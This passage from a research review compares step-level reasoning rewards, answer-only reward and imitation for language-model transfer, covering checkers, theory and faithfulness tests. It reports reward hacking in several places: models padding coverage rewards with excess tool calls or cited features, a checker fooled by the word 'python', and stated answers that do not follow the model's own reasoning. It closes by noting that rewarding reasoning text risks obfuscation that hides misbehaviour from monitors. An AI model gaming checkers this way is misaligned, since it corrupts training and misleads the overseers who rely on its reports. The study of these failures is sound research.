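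An equal-compute comparison would have to count the compute used to write rationales, sample traces and score steps. The imitation arms use less compute per question, so they could train on more questions or on more rationales per question. Both versions are worth running, because a wider range of questions might itself improve transfer.

The tests should include longer programs, stories about who holds which object, and subjects unrelated to code. Each arm also needs several training runs, because chance can produce differences like the 10-point gap between two of Puduppully and colleagues' models, which is larger than most of the effects at issue.

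*The Imitation Game* came closest to this design, but it used about 11 times as many examples for imitation as for reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues tried the step reward on only one model.

### Rewarding explanations that account for the evidence

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, ran one of the broadest transfer tests. They trained four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on abductive reasoning, which means inferring the likeliest explanation for some observations, as a doctor or detective does. The 1,920 training problems came from seven sources. Some asked for the cause of an event, others for a missing fact or the rule behind a cipher. The reward was

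R = (answer + coverage + direction) / 3

The answer score is 1 or 0. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns the coverage and direction scores. For coverage, it lists the details in the problem and gives the share that the trace links to its chosen explanation. For direction, it gives 1 if the trace reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if the trace assumes an explanation and works back, and 0.5 for a mixture.

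Neither score measures whether the steps are true. In one example, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling happily, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained with answer-only reward wrote that Brad had seen a shooting star reflected in the water and was happy to see something so rare. This far-fetched story accounts for both details, so it might earn a high coverage score. A wrong answer with full marks for coverage and direction earns 0.67, twice as much as a right answer that scores zero on both.

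For the imitation arm, Gemini 3 Flash was given the correct answers and wrote rationales for the same training problems. The researchers kept a rationale if its format and answer were right, without checking its steps. The table shows average scores on 11 unseen tasks, including medical questions, murder mysteries and debugging, for the two models they tried every method on.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
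|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 46.8 |
| Imitation | 43.5 | 46.4 |
| Answer-only reward | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Answer and coverage | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Answer and direction | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, coverage and direction | 52.1 | 54.1 |
| Answer-only reward on general reasoning problems | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The full reward beat answer-only reward on every task for all four models, by an average of 2.7 points. It beat imitation by much more, but answer-only reward accounts for about three quarters of that lead on Qwen3-4B and just over half on the other model. The choice of training problems mattered even more than the extra scores. With the same number of problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, answer-only reward left both models slightly worse than before (last row).

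Some of the averages depend heavily on one task. On murder mysteries, answer-only reward raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 26.4% to 56.4%, and this 30-point increase makes up nearly three quarters of the model's total gain. The further gain from coverage and direction was spread more evenly across the tasks.

Imitation was also at a disadvantage. In reinforcement learning, five passes through the problems with four samples each would produce 38,400 traces, compared with 1,920 fixed rationales for imitation. Salimi and colleagues don't claim equal compute. They limited most rationales to 350 tokens but allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens during reinforcement learning, so imitation may have taught the models to reason too briefly.

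These results are good evidence that scoring the reasoning can improve transfer, but only weak evidence about whether checking that the steps are true does, because the judge scored other qualities. Its scores may also help by breaking ties between responses or by passing on some of the larger model's knowledge.

Rewarding reasoning for being useful can also help, even without checking whether it is true. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut each trace off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller, fixed model finish it. They rewarded the model being trained when the smaller one reached the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 competition problems and tested it on problems from outside the training set. Accuracy on GSM8K was 92.0% with this reward and 89.4% with a reward for correct answers only. The corresponding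 figures were 53.5% and 52.8% on the AMC competition, and 14.8% and 11.6% on AIME, where the difference amounts to about one problem in 30.

Lee and colleagues needed fewer training steps to match answer-only reward on MATH, but each step included extra text from a second model. Yu and colleagues had used a similar reward, for traces that a second model could follow without the question, but it barely changed accuracy.

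### Does imitation only memorise?

Rewarding only the final answer often transfers better than imitation, even when nothing scores the reasoning. The best-known evidence comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

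The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps correct under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After imitation | After answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation made the model worse on every task, while reward made it better, though only by about three points in the card game. In navigation, the imitating model's score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, which suggests that it may have kept giving compass directions when the prompt asked for something else. That would be a serious failure to follow instructions, but not much evidence about the model's spatial reasoning.

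The two methods differed in more than the source of the text. During reinforcement learning, the model received feedback from a program on what was wrong with its answer and could try again, and Chu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts improved generalisation. They also had to start with some imitation because the model's output format was otherwise too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

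Later work suggests that the gap in generalisation between reinforcement learning and imitation depends on the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, starts from the view that reinforcement learning usually generalises better, but tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

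Earlier results vary in the same way. Imitation worked about as well as answer-only reward in *The Imitation Game*, but it made the model much worse in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which had only about 1,000 solutions to imitate. The claim that imitation only teaches memorisation is therefore too strong. The effect of imitation seems to depend on how many rationales the model is given, whether they are correct, and how closely they resemble its own writing.

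### When partial credit provides a missing signal

One theoretical argument for step rewards, which doesn't depend on whether the steps are true, is that an all-or-nothing reward often provides no training signal on hard questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q, and GRPO samples eight responses. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight get the same score, and so provide no training signal, in 92% of groups when q is 0.01, 66% when q is 0.05, and 2.5% when q is 0.37.

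Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, develop this argument for responses with several required parts. The variance of an all-or-nothing reward is q(1 − q), which approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of scores for the parts. If one part has weight w and its score varies independently of the others, then

variance of the total reward ≥ w² × variance of that part's score

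So the model gets a training signal as long as its responses differ in at least one such part, even if every final answer is wrong. The signal may still be unhelpful. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when responses differ only in a trivial part, that part determines the whole update.

*SEVA* illustrates both points. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to decide whether a document supported a claim and lay out its evidence, reasoning and verdict in a fixed structure. Its F1 score was 64.9 after imitation training. An all-or-nothing reward for the verdict did not improve it, while partial credit raised it to 69.0.

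The partial credit mostly measured the form of the reasoning steps. A step earned full marks if it named part of the claim, gave a valid judgement, quoted at least five characters of evidence and included an explanation of at least ten characters. A step that met these criteria by quoting an irrelevant sentence would earn the same marks. The share of well-formed responses rose from 72% to 100%, which may account for much of the higher score.

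It is also unclear whether the theory explains why the all-or-nothing reward failed. The model began with a success rate of about 37%. At that rate, few groups of responses should be all correct or all wrong unless the claims varied greatly in difficulty. In the paper's illustration, two of eight responses are correct and the advantages are only about ±0.04, but the standard GRPO formula gives about +1.7 for the correct responses and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

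### What answer labels reveal about steps

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that answer labels can be nearly as informative as step labels. They consider a fixed collection of traces, each labelled only with the sum of its steps' hidden scores. A learner can look for step scores that add up to these totals and then train as if someone had labelled every step.

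The pens traces show how step scores can be worked out from totals. Suppose each label counts the true equations in a trace, giving 2 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D, and each line scores between 0 and 1. Both of A's lines must then score 1, and both of B's must score 0. C has the same first line as A, so its second line must score 0. D has the same first line as B, so its second line must score 1.

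Real answer labels would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. C now totals 0, so "3 × 4 = 12" scores 0. D also totals 0, so "3 × 4 = 14" does too. The lines that produce 10 get all the credit, including B's false "14 − 2 = 10". The method recovers what each step contributes to the label, so if the label records whether the final answer is right, the scores may not reflect whether the steps are true.

The main theorem limits the error in predicting how well a new model will do. Up to a constant, the error is at most

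H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of traces, |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new model takes a step to how often the model that produced the data took it. Learning from step labels also requires data in proportion to C, so the extra data needed to learn from totals depends mainly on H. By this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many traces.

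This is surprising because errors could cancel, with one step scored too high and the next too low. The proof relies on many traces passing through the same situation with different beginnings and endings. Errors that cancelled in one combination of beginning and ending would show up in others.

The result depends on four assumptions:

- The label is the sum of the step scores.
- The correct scoring rule is among the candidates.
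- The data cover the steps that the new model will take.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation, not on how the model reached it.

The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy together for written reasoning. Many routes through a maze lead to the same cell, but the current situation in a trace is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each step is a single token, covering the steps essentially means covering whole traces. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, C is 2²⁰, or about a million, and the guarantee is of little use.

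They also prove that rewarding each step for how much it changes the model's success rate leads to the same best strategy as rewarding answers, while rewarding the rate itself can lead to a worse one. Suppose a model's success rate starts at 0.5. In one trace, the rates after each of three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, so the answer is wrong. In another, they are 0.3, 0.4 and 1, so the answer is right. Adding up the rates scores the wrong trace higher, at 1.8 against 1.7. Adding up the changes scores the right trace higher, at +0.5 against −0.5. VinePPO uses changes, whereas *Math-Shepherd* labels steps with rates. The changes always add up to the final result minus the starting rate, so they spread the answer reward over the steps without adding any information about truth.

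Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that gather new data as they train, as GRPO does, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that rewarding only final answers is enough when a related measure of coverage is small. But step labels can be far more informative, even in very short problems. In a two-step problem they construct, a learner with only final rewards needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of parameters in the reward. With step rewards, the number grows roughly as d².

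All these theorems concern how much data a learner needs to do well on the problem it trains on. They don't predict whether it will do better on a different problem.

### The cases side by side

Few experiments both check the steps with a program and test the model on a new kind of task. In those that do, rewarding steps usually works slightly better than rewarding only the answer, but this result often comes from a single training run. Several other studies tested only harder problems or new sources of the same task, which is a weaker form of transfer.

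| Case | Comparison | Transfer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Imitation and answer-only reward | Invented to real questions | Reward better, without step checks |
| Medical knowledge graph | Answer reward with and without path coverage | Longer questions, not reported separately | 2.7 points higher overall with coverage |
| Molecules | Before and after rewarding checked claims | None | Fewer false claims, similar accuracy |
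| Chess | Answer-only and step rewards | New positions and prompts only | Better analysis, similar moves |
| Puzzle games, first study | Rewards for wins and for solver-approved moves | General benchmarks | Solver 1.4 points higher |
| Puzzle games, second study | Win reward with and without solver score | Household and shopping tasks | Higher on average, uneven across games |
| Program execution (*The Imitation Game*) | Imitation, answer-only and step rewards | Tasks without code | Step reward 1.2 points above answer-only, on one model |
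| Logic puzzles | Answer-only reward and proved steps | Harder puzzles | 5 points higher, much sounder reasoning |
| Medical trials | Answer-only and step rewards | Reviews from other sources | 1.3 to 3.9 points higher |
| Charts | Imitation and full reward | Unfamiliar chart collections | Full reward 5.3 points higher |
| Mathematics and science (*PRIME*) | Judging answers, with and without derivations | Not tested separately | About 4 points higher with derivations |
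| Mazes | Imitating correct and swapped traces | New maze types | Swapped often better in small models, worse in a larger one |
| Generated word problems | Imitating correct, scrambled and swapped traces | Longer problems | Light scrambling harmless, swapped traces no help |
| Abductive reasoning (Salimi and colleagues) | Imitation, answer-only reward and judged reasoning | 11 unseen tasks | Judged reasoning best, but truth not scored |
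| Traces finished by another model (Lee and colleagues) | Answer-only and usefulness rewards | Other mathematics tests | 0.7 to 3.2 points higher, with no truth check |
| Cards and navigation (Chu and colleagues) | Imitation and answer-only reward | Changed rules | Reward helped, imitation hurt |
| Fact checking (*SEVA*) | All-or-nothing reward and partial credit | New datasets, mostly without the all-or-nothing control | About 4 points higher on the main test, mostly rewarding form |

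## Obstacles to checking reasoning in practice

Most experiments so far used problems that came with something to check the model's reasoning against. For an ordinary task, a developer has to find something to check against, extract claims from the model's writing and decide how to score them. Even then, the model's answer may not depend on the rewarded steps.

### Finding an object to check against

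Some questions, such as whether an essay is moving, have no underlying object to check an answer against. For these, developers often have a language model apply a list of criteria, called a rubric. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that a better judge can apply the criteria more accurately but can't fix a poor list. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model with a strong judge, yet other judges without the rubric preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.

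Other tasks have something approximate to check reasoning against, such as an organisation's written rules. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) generated rules that allow or block a request to a computer system based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. For each decision, a program listed every minimal set of features whose values determine the outcome regardless of the other features. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions, rewarding it according to how well the features it cited matched one of these sets. On new sets of rules, the model's score rose from 0.731 after imitation to an average of 0.871 over two runs with this reward.

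The researchers then deleted one rule from the checker's copy to simulate an outdated version. Deleting a rule changed between 2% and 10% of all possible decisions, depending on the rule, but the models still reached 0.875 and 0.840. The outdated checker gave wrong scores but usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and training that compares responses within a group depends mostly on ranking. An approximate checker can therefore be good enough, but this is hard to know in advance because most developers have no exact version to compare it with.

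### Getting claims out of prose

Next, a program has to find the claims. One option is to let the model write freely and translate the result. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each step into a logical formula, which a solver tested against the facts established so far. If the formula didn't follow, the language model looked for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", where Charlie was born in 2005, it supplied the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

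On three datasets, 76% to 81% of the answers were right, but only 15% to 45% of the traces passed, with the lowest rate on tax law. Most failed because the system found no adequate support for a step, and others because it couldn't translate a sentence. A passing trace can still be unsound because of the translation problem discussed earlier for logic puzzles, or because the language model invented a premise.

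Such a filter may still improve training data. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate Claude's traces, using either traces that passed the filter or a random selection. Accuracy was higher with the passing traces, at 51.1% versus 47.3% on logic puzzles and 79.7% versus 78.5% on biomedical questions. But the passing traces also contained more right answers, so the gain may not come from truer steps.

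The usual alternative is to make the model write its reasoning in a fixed format, which often requires training it to imitate examples first, as in chess. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires each step to list the facts it uses, an explanation and a new conclusion. This makes the claim easy to find, but a model still has to translate it into logic. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to extract claims about code and needs a different extraction method for each type of question.

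Developers can also have the model being trained write its own formulas, but it may misstate the problem. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model translates a puzzle's clues into formulas before reasoning about them. A solver confirms that the translated clues lead to exactly one answer, but a mistranslated clue could pass this test.

### Rewarding truth without rewarding trivia

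A checker covers only some of the claims in a trace, and its verdict may be uninformative when it covers few. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures separately how much of the material was translated into well-formed formal statements and how much the system proved. If little was translated, a missing proof is weak evidence of an error.

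A reward based on *precision*, the share of claims that are true, can also favor traces that make few, trivial claims. Suppose a solution needs ten facts. A trace with three true claims that only restate the question scores 100%, while a trace with ten claims, eight of which are true and state needed facts, scores 80%.

Adding *coverage*, the share of needed facts that the trace states, reverses this ranking. A common way to combine the two is

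score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

| Trace | Claims | True | Needed facts stated | Precision | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Useful | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Useful, plus ten trivial truths | 20 | 18 | 8 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Everything that might matter | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 100% | 33% |

The useful trace now scores higher than the trivial one, but adding true but trivial steps to it raises its score further, because its two errors then make up a smaller share of the steps. If the reward were coverage alone, the last trace would score highest.

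Models learn to exploit coverage rewards. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model earned reward for making the software calls that a chemistry question required, with no penalty for extra calls. It averaged 18.33 calls per question when about 3 were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its budget without answering. Adding precision to the reward solved the problem. Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same behaviour in written explanations. With a coverage-only reward, the model cited more and more features, and its score under that reward reached 0.974 while its true score fell to 0.692.

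In both cases, precision counted only needed items as correct. The padded trace in the table then has a precision of 8/20, and its score falls to 53%. This removes the incentive to pad with trivia but still encourages guessing. The useful trace's score is (2 × 8)/(10 + 10), where the denominator is the number of claims plus the number of needed facts. One more claim raises the denominator to 21, and raises the numerator by 2 if it states another needed fact. If the chance of that is above 40%, adding the claim raises the score on average, so the model can gain from claims that are more likely wrong than right. A heavier penalty for false claims would discourage such guesses, but it would also push the model back towards making a few safe statements.

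Ali and colleagues reward steps that are both valid and new, so they don't need a list of facts. A step gets no credit for novelty if it repeats a premise, follows from the puzzle's general rules alone, or follows from earlier steps. In the puzzle where Omar's badge opens the lab, "Omar has a badge" gets no credit because it repeats a premise. "Omar can enter the lab" gets credit, but a later step saying "someone can enter the lab" would not, because it follows from the earlier one. Their full reward, which also penalises contradictions, beat the best answer-only method by up to 15.4 points on one set of logic puzzles and 11.4 on another. However, a valid new step can still be irrelevant to the question.

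*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses an information-gain penalty for a similar purpose in questions about written passages. A learned judge scores the reasoning steps, so the approach needs no formal version of the text, but the judge's mistakes lead to wrong scores.

### Correct steps by another route

Coverage usually depends on a list drawn from one solution, but a correct trace may use different steps. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained models to write arithmetic solutions as graphs of calculations. The reward included one point for each input or result that also appeared in a reference graph.

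For the pens problem, the reference might have inputs 3, 4 and 2 and results 12 and 10, for a maximum of five points. If all the missing pens came from one box, a model could calculate 4 − 2 = 2 pens in that box, 3 − 1 = 2 full boxes, 2 × 4 = 8 pens in those, and 2 + 8 = 10 altogether. This solution is correct but earns four points because 12 is missing. The wrong solution 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 = 14 also earns four.

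A separate reward for the right answer would still favour the correct solution, but rewarding matches to the reference may not be worth the effort. In one test by Senatorov and colleagues, accuracy was 43.9% with this part of the reward and 44.0% without it.

*GlobalRAG* (2025), a method for answering questions that require several searches, scores the model's answers to subquestions but not the wording of its searches, which gives the model more freedom. It still scores the model against the subquestions in the reference plan. Arunkumar and colleagues go further by comparing the trace with every smallest sufficient set of features and scoring coverage by the best match. This was feasible with ten features, which have only 1,024 possible combinations, but each extra feature doubles that number. A prover can accept any valid derivation without a list of the alternatives, but it needs formal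 premises.

### When the checker is wrong

Rule-based checkers make mistakes too, often by rejecting correct work written in an unexpected form. Most of the evidence concerns final answers. In one audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that checkers reject correct work more often as models get stronger.

If errors are random, a simple formula estimates how much of the training signal remains:

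signal = 1 − share of wrong responses accepted − share of right responses rejected

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones keeps 70% of the training signal. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the model learns nothing, and if they add up to more, it learns the wrong behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen2.5-7B model whose score on competition mathematics rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

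Errors that a model can trigger deliberately are much more damaging. In another of the survey's experiments, a checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. The mathematics experiments showed that learned judges have this weakness too. In the puzzle games, corrupted solver labels cut success by almost half.

Checking each step also gives random errors more chances to affect the result, because one trace contains many claims. Arunkumar and colleagues made their program randomly misread whether the model had cited each feature. With ten features and a 15% error rate for each, about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Two models trained this way scored 0.678 and 0.648, worse than before reinforcement learning. With a 5% error rate, the score still rose to 0.821.

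One remedy is to send rejected responses to a second, more flexible checker. Gupta and Joshi report that using a small language model this way produced a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The second checker can also make errors, especially by accepting wrong responses.

Developers can also test a checker before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker preferred the worse of two. A checker that looked only at the decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the coverage-only checker did so 13.2% of the time. The test requires someone to know which explanations are better.

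### What checking costs

Checks by rule or stored computation can add little to training time, about 3% in chess. Checks by language models take much more computing. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, using a system that checks solutions when a model is used, not during training. The system rewrites each solution as a series of justified steps and gives an answer only if language models accept every step.

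It generated an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, about eight times as many as a single attempt. On graduate-level science questions, it answered only 35% of the time, and 87.6% of those answers were right, compared with 56.3% of first attempts. Sampling eight solutions and answering only when enough of them agreed was 82.9% accurate, also answering 35% of questions. The difference of about 5 points between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

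Many failures had nothing to do with bad reasoning. In a separate run on 100 problems, the system failed on 52 because it could not write the solution in the required form, so no judge saw those solutions. Developers using this system as a training reward would have to run it on every sampled response, and a formatting failure could look the same as a false step.

Running an expensive check only occasionally saves money, but it may not be enough if the model can exploit the cheaper checker. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one experiment, consulting a trusted checker on every tenth training step slowed learning but avoided a lasting plateau. Preventing outright collapse took a trusted check on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the text that fooled the cheaper checker.

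### When the answer doesn't follow from the steps

A solution's final answer and its steps often differ in correctness, as they did in chemistry. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions as wrong and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions as right.

Wrong steps can matter later even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues took false sentences from traces with correct answers and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about them. Two small models gave answers that the passage did not support on 59% and 49% of these questions. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the hardest of every five candidate questions.

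In chess, rewarding a model when its chosen move agreed with its analysis made the move depend more on the analysis. A stricter solution is to have a program carry out the written steps and use the result as the answer, as Li and Bian did with molecules.

### Executing the written reasoning

Senatorov and colleagues combined both ideas. Their models write a graph in which each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. A program executes the graph and takes the value of the last node as the answer. They first trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to imitate graphs written by GPT-4o. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding valid graphs, correct results and overlap with the reference.

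The table gives average accuracy in percent. GSM8K+ uses ordinary school problems but changes what the arithmetic symbols mean, so that "+" might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2". The prompt includes the new definitions.

| Training | GSM8K+ | iGSM | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating prose solutions | 24 | 49 | 40 |
| Imitating graphs | 33 | 47 | 14 |
| Answer-only reward, with prose traces | 8 | 32 | 61 |
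| Imitating graphs, then graph rewards | 35 | 59 | 19 |

The graph rewards gave the best results on GSM8K+ and iGSM but did badly on competition mathematics. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this partly to memorised solutions, which would help models that write prose. The format is probably also too narrow for many competition problems. The answer-only models had no imitation stage, which makes the comparison less even.

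In a separate experiment, the models also stated an answer after the graph. They earned 3 points if the stated answer matched the result of executing the graph and lost 0.5 points if it didn't, whether or not the answer was correct. Another reward favoured correct stated answers.

The researchers measured the difference in accuracy between the stated answers and the graph results. They also edited graphs, for example by changing an operation, then prompted the model to answer again. The last column shows how often the stated answer matched the graph both before and after the edit. ProofWriter is a set of logic questions.

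| Dataset | Accuracy gap in points: imitation → rewards | Followed the graph both times: imitation → rewards |
|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 1.0 → 0.2 | 44.0% → 48.2% |
| MATH | 1.7 → 0.4 | 21.4% → 40.2% |
| ProofWriter | 11.8 → 3.5 | 49.4% → 52.4% |
| GSM8K+ | 28.4 → 31.9 | 0% → 0% |

The editing test is more convincing because two sets of answers can be equally accurate without agreeing on individual problems. In that test, the answers followed the graphs more often after reward training on three datasets, but only about half the time at best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement reward because the other rewards changed at the same time.

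On GSM8K+, the agreement reward failed completely. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result on 44.3% of problems, but its stated answers were right on only 0.2% and matched the answers to the unaltered problems on 42.0%. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model recalled memorised answers. However, a model that read its own graph but applied ordinary arithmetic would produce the same answers, and the editing test would also score it at zero. In either case, GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce if no sampled answer agrees with its graph.

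Senatorov and colleagues call their measures "faithfulness", but the editing test is closer to causal importance as defined in the first section. The test can't show how the model produced the graph, since a model might compute an answer internally before writing calculations that lead to it.

### Linking prose to checked claims

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to link explanations to checks inside the model. Their models learn to write a short explanation followed by a claim that a program can check, such as a sorting program's running time. During training, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, averaged over the explanation. The classifier has to predict the program's verdict, and its error is added to the usual imitation loss:

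loss = imitation loss + weight × classifier loss

Some experiments add a further term for the claim itself. The experiments use no reinforcement learning, and the models are small, ranging from two-layer networks to GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters.

| Setting | Test | With classifier loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems | Replacing early activations changes the claim | 73–89% | 31% |
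| Lean proofs | Classifier predicts whether Lean accepts the proof | 100% | 51% |
| Go positions | Classifier predicts which of ten win-rate bands applies | 81% | 25% |
| Computer programs | Classifier predicts properties of the code | 98.6% | 28.6% |
| Fact checking | Classifier follows the evidence when it is swapped | 46% | 34% |

The models' activations usually came to contain the checked information, but their explanations did not always state it. One model correctly labelled the running time of a program that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest item as proportional to the square of the list's length, but its explanation began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass," and gave the wrong running time. In a controlled repeat with GPT-2, about 18% of explanations stated the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

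A model processes each word of an explanation in the context of the code before it, so its activations can carry facts about the code even when the words describe something else. Raising the weight on the classifier loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference to the explanations. The classifier was already perfect after one pass through the data, and its loss never directly rewarded the model for writing different words.

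However, the experiment's design exaggerates the problem. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired the programs with mismatched explanations, so the imitation loss taught the model to write irrelevant prose. The experiment shows that the classifier loss couldn't correct this, but not how often a model trained on accurate explanations would write irrelevant ones. They suggest rewarding the written claims through reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

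The classifier also can't show that the model uses the information the classifier finds. The artificial problems provide stronger evidence, because replacing the activations changed the claims. However, this worked only in the first of the model's two layers. Ananthula and Kumarappan say that a full account would require similar interventions while a fluent model writes its explanation.

Rewarding the text of a model's reasoning may also make that text less useful for detecting misbehaviour, a risk that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues raised in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025).
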